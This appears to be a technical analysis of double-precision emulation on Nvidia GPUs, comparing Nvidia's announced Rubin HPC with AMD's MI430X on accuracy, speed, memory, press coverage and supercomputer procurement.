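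In the example, the largest values are both 10³ and the largest product is 10⁰, so the format needs 3 + 3 − 0 = 6 extra digits. With 11 digits instead of 5, it can store 0.001 as accurately as the original format stored 1,000. The GPU does the same calculation in powers of two and uses the highest result for the whole matrix to choose the number of slices.

Covering the whole range of FP64 would take about 2,100 bits per number, which would be far too slow. Nvidia's *cuBLAS* (2026), the library's manual, gives a default maximum of 79 bits, about 26 more than native FP64. That is enough for the example's mismatch of a million, though handling it takes ten slices and 55 products instead of seven and 28. If the data need more than 79 bits, the library switches to native FP64.

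AMD's test lacked this safeguard. Świrydowicz and colleagues used GEMMul8, research software from RIKEN, with a fixed number of divisors. By Nvidia's formula, the matrices whose results were visibly wrong would have needed almost 70 extra bits, so cuBLAS in its default mode would have used native FP64 for them. The test shows that a fixed setting is unsafe, and Nvidia's researchers agree. In their own experiment with a wide range of exponents, emulation with a fixed number of bits also produced large errors, while the version that could switch to native FP64 stayed about as accurate as native FP64 throughout.

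But on the hardest inputs, it stayed accurate because it switched to the native units. Nvidia's guarantee therefore depends on the hardware that emulation is supposed to make less necessary. On the standard Rubin, switching to native FP64 would reduce the peak speed by a factor of six. On the B300, the same switch might make a program run dozens of times slower. A laboratory with difficult data would need to know how often its programs would switch.

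### What is proved about accuracy

Mathematicians can prove a lot about a single matrix multiplication. The integer products are exact, and so is the reconstruction from remainders if there are enough divisors. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* points out that accuracy therefore depends mainly on the digits the software cuts off when it first converts the inputs to integers. *Error Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Emulation Using Ozaki-II Scheme* (2026) analyses this error in detail for the slower, more careful of the scheme's two modes. Schwarz and colleagues also prove that their shortcut for estimating the number of extra digits needed can overstate it but never understate it.

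The number of digits needed and the speed both depend on the input. Schwarz and colleagues expect emulation to be as precise as native FP64 when all the values have the same sign. When positive and negative values cancel, as in the pressure differences that drive air, the two methods round differently even with extra digits, and either may be more accurate. The paper's main test of error growth was fairly easy because it used random numbers between 0 and 1, which never cancel.

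The condition number, by contrast, didn't affect how closely the emulated results matched the native ones. This number measures how strongly a matrix can amplify small errors, and Świrydowicz and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10¹⁷. The match doesn't prove that either result was correct, because native FP64 is itself unreliable at 10¹⁷.

Emulation was even better than native double precision at giving the same results on different chips. The AMD researchers multiplied the same matrices on three GPUs, one from AMD and two from Nvidia. The emulated results were identical to the last bit, while the native results differed slightly because each chip adds numbers in a different order. Identical results make it much easier to find errors in a program after moving it to a new supercomputer.

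In practice, Nvidia's library can lose this advantage. Emulation needs extra memory, and if the library cannot get enough, it uses native FP64 for that multiplication. Two runs of the same program may therefore differ slightly, and Nvidia advises users who need identical results to reserve the memory in advance. Nvidia also warns that emulated results do not comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. This non-compliance matters mostly for special values such as infinity.

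### How much faster it is

Świrydowicz and colleagues also measured the speed of emulation on the three GPUs. The table shows their results in TFLOPS for matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, using 16 divisors with 8-bit integers or 12 with FP8. (The GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 GPU with a CPU.)

| GPU | Native FP64 | Emulated with 8-bit integers | Emulated with FP8 | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
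| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 | Not reported | 2.0× |
| Nvidia B200 | 36 | 127 | 67 | 3.5× |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 74 | 67× |

The 67-fold speed-up on the GB300 mostly reflects how slow its native FP64 is. Its emulated speed is only slightly higher than the MI355X's native speed and well below the B200's emulated speed. The results still support Nvidia's argument, especially as they come from a competitor. Emulation made the GB300, which has almost no FP64 hardware, about twice as fast at large matrix multiplications as the B200's native units, and it also doubled the speed of AMD's own chip.

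Emulation is faster than native double precision only when the matrices are large, however. With 1,024 rows and columns, emulation with 8-bit integers ran at only 29% of native speed on the B200 and 17% on the MI355X. Small matrices are slow because emulation also has to prepare the inputs and reassemble the results. Doubling the number of rows and columns quadruples this extra work but increases the multiplication eightfold, so the extra work takes a smaller share of the time as matrices grow. It still takes some time on large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues calculated a maximum speed-up of about seven from the B200's 8-bit peak, but they measured at most 3.7 with the same 16 divisors.

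Awkward matrix sizes are a smaller problem. Tensor cores work on blocks of fixed size, so a matrix with 4,097 rows and columns leaves some blocks nearly empty. On the MI355X, such mismatches reduce the speed of native FP64 by less than 5% but could reduce the speed of emulation by more than 25%, because emulation repeats the waste in each of its multiplications.

Nvidia's own measurements for its data-centre chips are similar. Schwarz and colleagues used slices instead of remainders and kept 55 bits. Emulation was up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on the GB200, which contains B200-generation GPUs, and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, a card with little native FP64. The safety checks took less than 10% of the running time.

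They then tried a complete QR factorization on the RTX Pro 6000. This calculation breaks a matrix into two simpler ones and is a common step in fitting data. It ran up to 3.7 times as fast as before. When the software chose the number of slices itself, usually eight or nine, the result was as accurate as with native FP64. Using a fixed 55 bits was slightly faster, but the error gradually grew with the size of the matrix.

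Some scientific programs can manage with fewer bits. Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes tests of Quantum Espresso, a materials science program that uses density functional theory. On the RTX Pro 6000, the whole program ran 1.5 times as fast with automatic settings and nearly three times as fast with only 39 bits. The output still agreed to 12 significant digits. The automatic settings used more than 55 bits because they preserve the accuracy of each multiplication, regardless of how the program uses the result.

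Exploiting that difference takes an expert, because someone has to establish that 39 bits are enough for a particular calculation. AMD's complaint about low precision, that programmers must work out where it is safe, applies here too. Nvidia's *GEMM-based Emulation in cuEST*, the documentation of a quantum chemistry library, advises developers to run their own benchmarks and set their own standards for precision. Argonne National Laboratory has started an independent study, *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, to find out when Nvidia's emulation is safe and when its overhead is too high.

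### Where AMD's 10% comes from

AMD said that emulation suits fewer than 10% of HPC workloads and claimed at SC26 that Ozaki schemes triple memory use, as Kampman reports. Both claims appear to be based on the paper by Świrydowicz and colleagues.

The reasoning behind the first claim is sound. In a large matrix multiplication, the GPU slices each number once and then uses the slices thousands of times. In a sparse matrix-vector multiplication, it uses each matrix entry only once, so slicing the entry would take more work than multiplying it directly. Many other calculations, such as adding two lists of numbers or updating the temperature in a grid cell, contain no matrix multiplication that could run on the tensor cores. The standard Rubin does all of this work at 33 TFLOPS at most, not 200.

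The 10% figure has much weaker support. FP64 matrix multiplication was dominant in only one of the paper's 11 applications and benchmarks, AMD's version of the HPL benchmark. One in 11 is 9%, which is presumably the source of "less than 10%", since the paper gives no survey of a wider range of programs. The list also leaves out quantum-mechanical programs like Quantum Espresso, which are the kind that benefits. Adding two of them would have raised the share to 23%.

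In January 2026, AMD's Nicholas Malaya, who co-wrote the paper, said that 60 to 70% of workloads would gain little from emulation, according to TechBriefly (2026). This does not contradict the later figure of "less than 10%", since a program may gain something from emulation without being well suited to it. But it suggests a sizeable middle group, which a laboratory would overlook if it considered only the later figure.

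Vector programs gain nothing from emulation, but Dan Ernst, who is responsible for supercomputing products at Nvidia, said memory bandwidth limits them anyway (Gülen, 2026, *Nvidia hits 200 teraFLOP emulated FP64 for scientific computing*). That is true of most of the kernels AMD measured, but 38% would become limited by arithmetic on the standard Rubin, and emulation would help only the few of those that multiply large matrices.

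The share of suitable programs could grow if programmers rewrote more of their calculations as matrix multiplications. Lockwood's notes on the *Ozaki scheme* mention that Nvidia has developed an alternative to the Fourier transforms in some fluid simulations. Matsuoka's plan to replace FP64 hardware with FP8 emulation in software goes much further. ServerNews' *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль* (2026) summarizes the claim more cautiously, as applying to certain workloads on Nvidia's new chips. Laboratories would have to rewrite and test old programs to benefit.

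### Does emulation triple memory use?

The second claim is correct for the software that AMD tested. Multiplying two 40,960-by-40,960 matrices in native double precision takes about 37.5 gigabytes of memory for the inputs and the result. With 16 divisors, GEMMul8 needed another 83 gigabytes. The B200 ran out of memory at this size.

Memory use roughly triples because of the number of remainders the method stores. Native double precision takes 24 bytes per matrix position, eight in each of the two inputs and eight in the result. The remainder method adds one byte per divisor in each of the three matrices, or 48 bytes for 16 divisors, and apparently another four for a 32-bit total. This brings the total to 76 bytes, about three times the native 24.

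Emulation's need for extra memory is a disadvantage in HPC, where many applications are already short of it, as Lockwood notes. But a program's total memory use triples only if the matrices it is multiplying make up nearly all of its data. The program can also reuse the extra space for the next multiplication. If a simulation stores 100 gigabytes of data and multiplies matrices that take up five gigabytes at a time, emulation would need about 11 gigabytes more, an increase of 11%.

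Nvidia's library also needs less extra memory. Its manual gives a maximum of 8 gigabytes, which implies that the library processes very large matrices in portions. Those 8 gigabytes would increase memory use by about 20% for the matrices in AMD's test, and they are less than 3% of the standard Rubin's memory. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) notes that the remainder method could in theory work with a fixed amount of extra memory, however many divisors it uses. The tripling depends largely on how programmers implement Ozaki schemes, although Kampman's headline presents it as a property of the schemes in general.

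### What emulation does to AMD's lead

For programs that mix sparse and dense work, emulation could remove much of AMD's advantage. In the earlier simulation that was 80% sparse and 20% dense, the MI430X was about 30% faster than the standard Rubin. If Rubin emulates the dense part at 200 TFLOPS, that lead shrinks to about 7%. For the program that divides its time evenly between sparse and dense work, the lead shrinks from 90% to about 10%.

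These assumptions favour Nvidia. The matrices must be large, the data must not force the library back to native FP64, and Rubin must come close to its listed speed. AMD's customers may also be able to use emulation on the MI430X. Świrydowicz and colleagues plan to compare emulated and native FP64 on that chip when it becomes available.

Emulation does not speed up a program in the middle of the roofline, such as one that does five vector operations per byte, because the work does not consist of matrix multiplications. The MI430X would still run it 3.5 times as fast as the standard Rubin. Such programs are the best argument for native FP64, even though HPL and quantum chemistry codes seem to need it most.

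Rubin HPC could be better or worse at emulation than the standard Rubin, because emulated speed depends on its tensor cores, and their number is still unknown. If Rubin HPC has fewer tensor cores, it will need more native FP64 just to match the standard chip at multiplying matrices.

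## How the press compared Rubin HPC with AMD's MI430X

Reporters had to assess Rubin HPC within a day or two of the announcement, without knowing its FP64 speed. Most compared it with Nvidia's own GPUs, and few compared it directly with the MI430X. Some earlier articles used figures for a different Rubin chip.

### AMD's lead in time

Guyot (2026) made the boldest comparison in *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre*, published on the French technology site Clubic on 18 November. Guyot wrote in the headline that AMD "a déjà pris une longueur d'avance" (has already taken a lead), and added in the summary that Rubin HPC is planned for 2028 and will have to compete with the MI430X, which AMD expects as early as 2027.

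The French phrase can mean either being ahead or having a head start. The dates support only the second meaning. Each company has named a year for its chip, so the dates can be compared as plans. Based on the years alone, the gap could be anywhere from a few weeks (December 2027 to January 2028) to almost two years.

The word "already" also slightly overstates AMD's progress, since AMD has not started selling its chip either. Amir (2026), in *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*, pointed out in July that nobody could buy one until 2027. AMD's engineers have so far only projected the FP64 speed that the title refers to.

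Scientists will also have to wait for laboratories to install the chips. In *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*, Mujtaba expects the MI430X to be in Discovery, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, by 2028. Some AMD customers may therefore start using the MI430X in the same year Nvidia starts selling Rubin HPC.

### Comparisons with Nvidia's own chips

Deutscher and Dobler (2026, *Nvidia stellt Rubin HPC mit über 50.000 CUDA-Kernen vor*) both compared Rubin HPC's core count with the standard Rubin's. Dobler also noted that Nvidia had not given the new chip's FP64 speed or memory.

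The core count is safest for comparing Rubin HPC with the standard Rubin, because Nvidia presumably counts CUDA cores the same way on both chips. But 74% more cores means 74% more 32-bit arithmetic only if both chips run at the same clock rate. Designers sometimes run a larger chip more slowly to limit power consumption. If Rubin HPC's clock were 10% slower than the standard Rubin's, the gain would be 57%.

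Schilling (2026), in the headline of *Rubin HPC* for the German site Hardwareluxx, called the chip Nvidia's next GPU generation. That could mislead buyers into expecting it to be faster than the standard Rubin at AI as well, which Nvidia has not promised. Nvidia presents Rubin HPC as an addition to its current platform, and only the NVLink connection is officially a generation newer.

Lilly called the core count a record for Nvidia but "only part of the story", and reproduced the company's claim of three times the performance of Blackwell. This claim might seem to offer an indirect comparison with AMD, since the speeds of the Blackwell chips are public. But the result depends entirely on which speed Nvidia has tripled:

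| If the claim refers to | Blackwell | Three times Blackwell | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native FP64 on the B200 | 37 TFLOPS | 111 TFLOPS | 288 TFLOPS |
| Native FP64 on the B300 | 1.25 TFLOPS | 3.75 TFLOPS | 288 TFLOPS |
| Emulated FP64 matrix multiplication | 150 TFLOPS | 450 TFLOPS | No figure |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 24 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |

(The 150 TFLOPS comes from Digital Citizen's *AMD MI430X targets 200 TFLOPs of FP64 performance for future supercomputers*. The article does not label it as emulated, but it is four times the B200's native matrix speed.)

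Depending on which of these readings is right, AMD's chip could be 77 times as fast as Nvidia's or about 3% slower. Nvidia may also have meant something else, such as an average over several programs. Readers therefore can't tell from the claim which company is ahead.

### The question about FP64

TechSpot and ServerNews both asked about double precision. TechSpot wrote that it matters whether Rubin HPC devotes more silicon to native FP64, because AMD is promoting "far stronger double-precision performance". AMD's projected speed is indeed far higher than the standard Rubin's. There is no figure for Rubin HPC to compare it with, so TechSpot was right to leave the question open.

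ServerNews said the announcement formally marked Nvidia's return to traditional HPC after years of focusing on AI. It added that investors need to know whether the chip will narrow Nvidia's gap with AMD in high-precision work.

"Return" is accurate if it means that Nvidia is again designing a GPU mainly for simulation, though the company never stopped selling to laboratories. Nothing Nvidia has said about Rubin HPC supports the word if it means a return to fast native FP64.

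ServerNews is right about the gap, which does not depend on AMD's projections for 2027. AMD's MI355X, which the company is already replacing, has a native FP64 peak of 78.6 TFLOPS, more than twice that of either the B200 or the standard Rubin. Rubin HPC would have to more than double the standard Rubin's native FP64 speed to match it.

Kampman covered AMD's side of the dispute for Tom's Hardware the day after Nvidia's announcement, but that article compares the MI430X with Nvidia's emulation method, not with Rubin HPC. AMD's criticism of emulation would apply fully to simulations limited by arithmetic if Rubin HPC has few native FP64 units, but would matter much less if it has plenty.

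### Why the core counts do not compare

Nvidia advertises more than 50,000 CUDA cores, while AMD lists 256 workgroup processors. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a CUDA core is a single arithmetic unit and a workgroup processor is a block of them. Peddie reports that AMD's blocks use "Wave32 execution", which means they handle threads in groups of 32.

AMD's blocks are more like Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors than its individual cores. Rubin HPC would have at least 391 multiprocessors if Nvidia keeps 128 cores in each. Comparing those 391 with AMD's 256 blocks makes more sense than comparing 50,000 cores with 256 blocks, but neither comparison measures speed.

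For example, the standard Rubin has 224 multiprocessors, which is 88% as many blocks as the MI430X has, but only 11% of its native FP64 speed. The difference is even larger within AMD's own range. The MI455X has as many workgroup processors as the MI430X, but its native FP64 speed is about 5 TFLOPS instead of 288, so the number of blocks doesn't show how many FP64 units AMD has put in each one.

### What 50,000 cores could deliver

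The core count can at least show what Nvidia would have to change to match AMD. The following illustrative calculation assumes that Rubin HPC has exactly 50,000 cores and runs at the standard Rubin's clock rate.

The standard Rubin performs 33 trillion native FP64 operations per second with 28,672 cores, or about 1.15 billion per core. (Separate FP64 units do this work, so the figure is only an average.) At the same rate per core, Rubin HPC would reach

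50,000 × 1.15 billion ≈ 58 TFLOPS

This is a fifth of the 288 TFLOPS that AMD projects for the MI430X. To match AMD, Nvidia would need 5.76 billion operations per core, about five times the standard Rubin's rate.

It could get part of the way by adding FP64 units. Nvidia lists the standard Rubin at 130 TFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, so its FP64 speed is about a quarter of its FP32 speed. On the A100 and H100 the proportion was half. With 50,000 cores at the standard Rubin's clock rate, the FP32 peak would be about 227 TFLOPS, and the FP64 peak would depend on the proportion Nvidia chose:

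| FP64 speed as a share of FP32 speed | Native vector FP64 | Share of the MI430X's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32, as on the GTX 1080 Ti gaming card | 7 TFLOPS | 2% |
| About 1/4, as on the standard Rubin | 58 TFLOPS | 20% |
| 1/2, as on the A100 and H100 | 113 TFLOPS | 39% |
| Equal | 227 TFLOPS | 79% |

Going back to the H100's ratio of FP64 units to CUDA cores would roughly double Rubin HPC's FP64 speed, but AMD's chip would still be about 2.5 times as fast. Even with one full-speed FP64 unit for every CUDA core, Nvidia would need a 27% higher clock rate or about 63,500 cores to match it. The figure of "more than 50,000" cores allows for extra ones, but the simplest four-die layout has only 57,344, which would give 260 TFLOPS if FP64 ran as fast as FP32.

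Nvidia could also bring back fast native FP64 in the tensor cores. If Rubin HPC had the H100's proportions throughout, it would reach about 227 TFLOPS on matrix multiplication, but programs that don't multiply matrices would still be limited to 113 TFLOPS.

AMD would keep its lead in native vector FP64 if Rubin HPC resembled any of these earlier Nvidia designs. That is a reason to doubt that Nvidia will match AMD's figure, but it doesn't show how fast Rubin HPC will be. Nvidia has two years to finish a chip for a different market, and it need not keep any of its earlier ratios of FP64 speed to core count. The same core count could deliver anywhere from 7 TFLOPS to more than 227.

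### Earlier headlines about "Rubin"

Until November 2026, "Rubin" meant the standard GPU in articles that compared it with AMD's chip. In May, AMD made its sixfold claim about "the next-gen NVIDIA Rubin architecture", and Mujtaba put the ratio in a headline. Now that Nvidia has given the name to a second GPU, someone who finds that headline could easily think it covers Rubin HPC too.

AMD's memory claim has the same problem. According to Peddie, AMD outlined the MI430X on 12 November, four days before Nvidia's announcement, and claimed 50% more memory than Nvidia's Vera Rubin configuration. The claim is correct for the standard Rubin. If Rubin HPC has eight sites for HBM, as one report suggests, Nvidia could match AMD's 432 gigabytes by fitting 54 gigabytes at each site.

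The earlier articles contain other traps:

- Mujtaba's headline applies the sixfold advantage to "Classic-HPC Workloads", but the ratio is between two peak arithmetic speeds. For multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, which depends on memory bandwidth, the MI430X's advantage over the standard Rubin would be about 21% at the 19.2 terabytes per second in Nvidia's specification table, or 6% at the 22 that Nvidia gives elsewhere.
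- Digital Citizen reports that the MI430X can reach "up to 200 TFLOPs", whereas AMD's own wording was "more than 200". A minimum has become a maximum.
- Digital Citizen's table also puts native and emulated speeds in one column. It gives 67 TFLOPS for matrix multiplication on Hopper (the H100's generation), 150 on Blackwell and 200 on Rubin. This looks like steady progress in FP64 hardware, but only the first figure is native.

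If Nvidia published an FP64 figure for native vector arithmetic, as AMD has, buyers could compare the chips directly on that measure, but they would need more information to choose one. Peddie (2026), in *AMD and Rubin demand careful comparisons*, discusses the MI455X and the standard Rubin, for which both companies have published far more detail. Even for those chips, Peddie advises buyers to get performance measurements on their own kind of work, energy consumption figures and suppliers' quotations.

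Energy use and price could matter a great deal because Nvidia may count a package of two or four dies as one GPU. If Rubin HPC matched the MI430X's 288 TFLOPS per GPU but used twice as much power, a laboratory with a fixed power supply could run only half as many Rubin HPC GPUs as MI430Xs.

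## Will laboratories wait for a chip due in 2028?

A laboratory that wants a supercomputer in 2027 can order one with the standard Rubin or the MI430X, but not with Rubin HPC. Several have already chosen, and none appears to have announced an order for Rubin HPC, which is unsurprising because the chip was announced only a few weeks ago. But laboratories choose their machines so early that some have already decided for 2028.

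### How laboratories buy supercomputers

A large laboratory usually publishes its requirements and invites bids. Most bidders are system manufacturers such as HPE, Dell and Bull, which buy GPUs from Nvidia or AMD and supply a complete machine, including its network, storage and cooling.

Bidders often have to promise how fast the machine will run a set of programs from the laboratory's own workload. If the GPU does not exist yet, they estimate its speed from older chips and engineering models. The laboratory runs the programs after installation and may withhold payment if they are too slow. A bidder would therefore need to know much more about Rubin HPC than Nvidia has published. Chipmakers commonly give unpublished specifications to large customers in confidence, so the lack of public information is a bigger problem for small buyers than for national laboratories.

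Power is another limit. El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $21 million a year. A new power supply can take years to build, so many laboratories have to choose the machine that does the most work with the power they already have.

How long a laboratory waits for a machine depends partly on whether the chip is already on sale. Jon Peddie Research reports that the US Department of Energy chose AMD in 2025 for two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Lux uses the MI355X, which AMD was already selling, and was running in time for the November 2026 TOP500 list. Discovery will use the MI430X, and Oak Ridge plans to install it in 2028, three years after the department chose AMD. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, puts the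 deal for both machines at $1 billion.

Other buyers move faster or leave the choice of chip open. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, has awarded Bull a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, a machine in Finland with MI430X GPUs (Lilly (2026), in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*). Lilly reported the award in September 2026, with installation expected in the second half of 2027. The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart signed a contract in December 2023 for two machines, Hunter in 2025 and Herder in 2027, and chose Herder's GPU later.

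If laboratories typically choose a chip one to three years before they receive it, those that want Rubin HPC at the end of 2028 have to choose it between late 2025 and late 2027. Nvidia's announcement came too late for laboratories that need the full three years but in time for the others.

### The machines on order

The table lists the main systems that laboratories have announced with the MI430X or the standard Rubin.

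| System | Site | GPU | Planned date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, US | MI430X | 2028 | AI training and inference, AI agents, simulation |
| Alice Recoque | France | MI430X | Not stated | Large simulations, data analysis, AI |
| Herder | Stuttgart, Germany | MI430X | 2027 | Simulation, especially in engineering, and AI |
| LUMI-AI | Kajaani, Finland | MI430X | Second half of 2027 | Main computer for Europe's "AI factory" programme |
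| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Standard Rubin | 2027 | Astrophysics, environmental and life sciences |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley, US | Standard Rubin | Not stated | Simulation, AI, data from scientific instruments |
| Mission | Los Alamos, US | Standard Rubin | Not stated | National security |
| Vision | Los Alamos, US | Standard Rubin | Not stated | Open research, from materials to fusion |
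| Veritas | Los Alamos, US | Standard Rubin | Not stated | Scientific work by AI agents |

Most of these entries come from announcements by AMD in May and Nvidia in June, and each company stresses the uses that suit its chip. AMD gives no date for Alice Recoque, but the machine is very unlikely to be finished before the MI430X goes on sale in 2027.

Nearly all of these machines are meant for both simulation and AI, including those with AMD's double-precision chip. According to Lilly, AMD claims that LUMI-AI will have up to 10 times the AI capacity of its predecessor, LUMI, but less than twice its HPC capacity. AMD also describes Discovery as one of the first "AI factory" supercomputers in the United States. If Rubin HPC has few tensor cores, it could be a poor fit for the kind of machine most of these laboratories are buying.

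Alice Recoque's performance target also favours AMD, which expects the machine to exceed one exaflop on HPL. Reaching one exaflop with native FP64 alone would take more than 30,000 standard Rubin GPUs, even at their peak speed. A laboratory with such a target would be unlikely to choose Rubin HPC until it knew the chip's FP64 speed.

The Nvidia customers on the list are evidently willing to run simulations on the standard Rubin. The Leibniz centre expects Blue Lion to have about 30 times the computing power of its current system. For such laboratories, Rubin HPC has to compete with the standard Rubin as well as AMD's chips.

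### Shares of the TOP500

AMD and Nvidia both claim large shares of the TOP500, but the figures are weak evidence about their GPUs. According to Roach's headline, AMD has more than 40% of the November 2026 list, while Nvidia claimed 81% of the June list.

AMD's share comes mainly from its CPUs, which were in 199 of the 500 systems in November, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Nvidia's share includes its networking equipment, which connected 376 systems in June. A machine with AMD CPUs, an Nvidia network and no GPU would count towards both shares.

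Far more systems use Nvidia's GPUs than any other company's. In June, TOP500 counted 276 systems with accelerators, mostly GPUs. Of these, 169 (61%) had Nvidia's Hopper or Ampere chips, the generations of the H100 and A100, and 32 (12%) had AMD's Instinct chips. The Nvidia figure excludes its other generations. Günsch reports in *445.000 im Durchschnitt* that Hopper alone was in 110 systems by November.

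AMD is ahead among the largest machines. Its GPUs are in four of the top ten systems, which together reach 4.2 exaflops on HPL, while Nvidia's are in three, which together reach 2.0. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, counts only machines new to the list and excludes those owned by cloud and telecom companies, arguing that these machines do no real HPC work. The two companies are much closer on that count.

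These shares all reflect past choices. TOP500 (2026) found only 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever, and the top ten had not changed since June. The machines that dropped off had been listed for an average of 5.4 years, according to 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算*, an analysis on a Chinese financial site. Nobody has yet installed an MI430X or Rubin HPC system that could appear on the list.

The newest systems better reflect recent buying. Of the 28 in the same analysis, 14 use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and six use Hopper. Research institutes and universities own 24 of the 28. Many of these buyers were willing to accept Blackwell's slower matrix FP64, perhaps because they wanted the machines for AI.

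But all 14 Blackwell systems use the B200 or the GB200 rather than the B300, which has almost no native FP64. Scientific buyers may be avoiding the B300, or some may have bought it and not submitted a result because the machine would do badly on HPL.

### Moving code between CUDA and ROCm

A laboratory with a lot of CUDA code has a reason to stay with Nvidia, because AMD's GPUs use a different programming system called ROCm. The two are fairly similar, though. For example, a CUDA program reserves GPU memory with cudaMalloc, and the ROCm equivalent is hipMalloc. AMD supplies tools that make most of these substitutions automatically, and AI coding agents can now do much of the remaining rewriting.

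Libraries can be harder to replace. AMD has its own versions of the common ones, such as those for dense and sparse matrices, but a laboratory that depends on one of Nvidia's newer specialized tools may find no equivalent.

Programmers also have to tune the code again. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI250X and MI300A use groups of 64, so a program that assumes 32 may run slowly or give wrong answers on those AMD chips. Peddie reports that the MI430X uses groups of 32, so CUDA code will probably be easier to move to it than to its predecessors. Scientists still have to check that the new version gives correct results, which can take longer than translating the code.

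Some laboratories avoid much of this work by using a portability layer such as Kokkos, which lets programmers write one version of a program and compile it for either company's GPUs. Others have already switched, including Oak Ridge, which moved from Nvidia GPUs in its Summit supercomputer to AMD GPUs in Frontier after years of federally funded work on scientific software.

The cost of moving programs matters less for a large machine. Suppose a laboratory has 30 important programs and each takes two programmers six months to move. At $200,000 per person per year, that comes to $6 million, which is just over 1% of the roughly $450 million LUMI-AI contract but 30% of the price of a $20 million university cluster. This may partly explain why AMD's GPUs are in a small number of very large supercomputers.

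For laboratories that already use AMD, existing code is a reason not to wait, because they would have to adapt their programs to move to Rubin HPC. Oak Ridge, the LUMI centre and Stuttgart all run AMD GPUs today and have ordered more.

AMD's software is also improving. In *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*, Morgan (2026) credits this partly to large cloud companies that want an alternative to Nvidia. But those companies mostly need AI software, so their help may do less for a sparse solver or a weather model.

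### Plans that changed

Morgan cites an industry saying that customers "don't buy products, they buy roadmaps". A laboratory that waits for Rubin HPC would rely on Nvidia's roadmap for about two years, and two other members of the Rubin family have not turned out as planned.

Nvidia announced Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a GPU for the first stage of running an AI model, in which the model processes a long input. Nvidia expected it to be available at the end of 2026 but has since cancelled it. ServerNews cites the cancellation as a reason to be cautious about Rubin HPC.

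In March 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra with four GPU dies and a terabyte of memory, due in the second half of 2027. Nvidia has since reportedly scaled back that design, though it seems not to have cancelled the chip. If Nvidia found a four-die package too difficult to make, it may have the same trouble with Rubin HPC, which may also need four dies.

Both were chips for AI, where customers' needs change quickly. Scientific programs change more slowly, so demand for Rubin HPC is less likely to disappear before the chip is ready. But the scientific market is much smaller, so Nvidia would lose less revenue by dropping a scientific chip.

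A cancelled chip can delay a supercomputer for years. In 2015, Argonne National Laboratory ordered its Aurora machine, which was due in 2018 and would use a planned Intel processor called Knights Hill. Intel cancelled the processor in 2017, and Argonne had to agree on a new design. Aurora first appeared on the TOP500 list in November 2023.

AMD's 2027 date is also a plan, and a delay of a few months could push LUMI-AI and Herder into 2028. Morgan now considers AMD's roadmaps "absolutely trustworthy", but recalls that the company lost much of its credibility when it withdrew from the data-centre market about 15 years ago. Lux counts in AMD's favour, although it uses an existing chip, which makes it easier to deliver on time.

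AMD's customers still face less risk of cancellation, because AMD has several large public contracts for the MI430X and would have to break or renegotiate all of them if it cancelled the chip. Nvidia has no known commitment of this kind for Rubin HPC.

### How much faster Rubin HPC would have to be

Waiting makes sense if the later machine does enough extra work to make up for the work lost during the delay. Suppose a laboratory can install MI430Xs at the end of 2027 or the same number of Rubin HPC GPUs a year later, and will replace either machine at the end of 2032. Its old computer, which is a fifth as fast as the MI430X system, keeps running until the new one is installed.

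The AMD machine does five years of work. If the laboratory waits, it gets the equivalent of 0.2 years from the old computer and then has four years with the new one. Rubin HPC breaks even if it is *x* times as fast as the MI430X, where

0.2 + 4*x* = 5, so *x* = 1.2

Rubin HPC therefore has to be 20% faster on the laboratory's programs. If the wait is two years, the equation becomes 0.4 + 3*x* = 5, and the chip has to be 53% faster.

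If its bandwidth grew in proportion to its cores, Rubin HPC would run sparse multiplications and simple stencils about 65% faster, enough to justify even a two-year wait. If the bandwidth stayed at the standard Rubin's level, only sparse data acceleration could make the wait worthwhile. For programs limited by native FP64, the chip would need about 346 TFLOPS to justify even a one-year wait.

The calculation leaves out price, power and the value of earlier results. It also assumes that the old computer will last until the new chip arrives, but a laboratory whose maintenance contract ends in 2027 cannot wait, whatever Nvidia discloses about the chip.

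Waiting best suits laboratories that have CUDA programs, mostly sparse workloads and a computer that will last until 2029. They lose little by delaying their choice until Nvidia gives them figures. Others could buy in stages, as Stuttgart has done, by installing standard Rubin GPUs in 2027 and reserving space, power and money for a second set of racks. They should not commit to Rubin HPC for that second stage until a manufacturer guarantees how fast it will run their programs.
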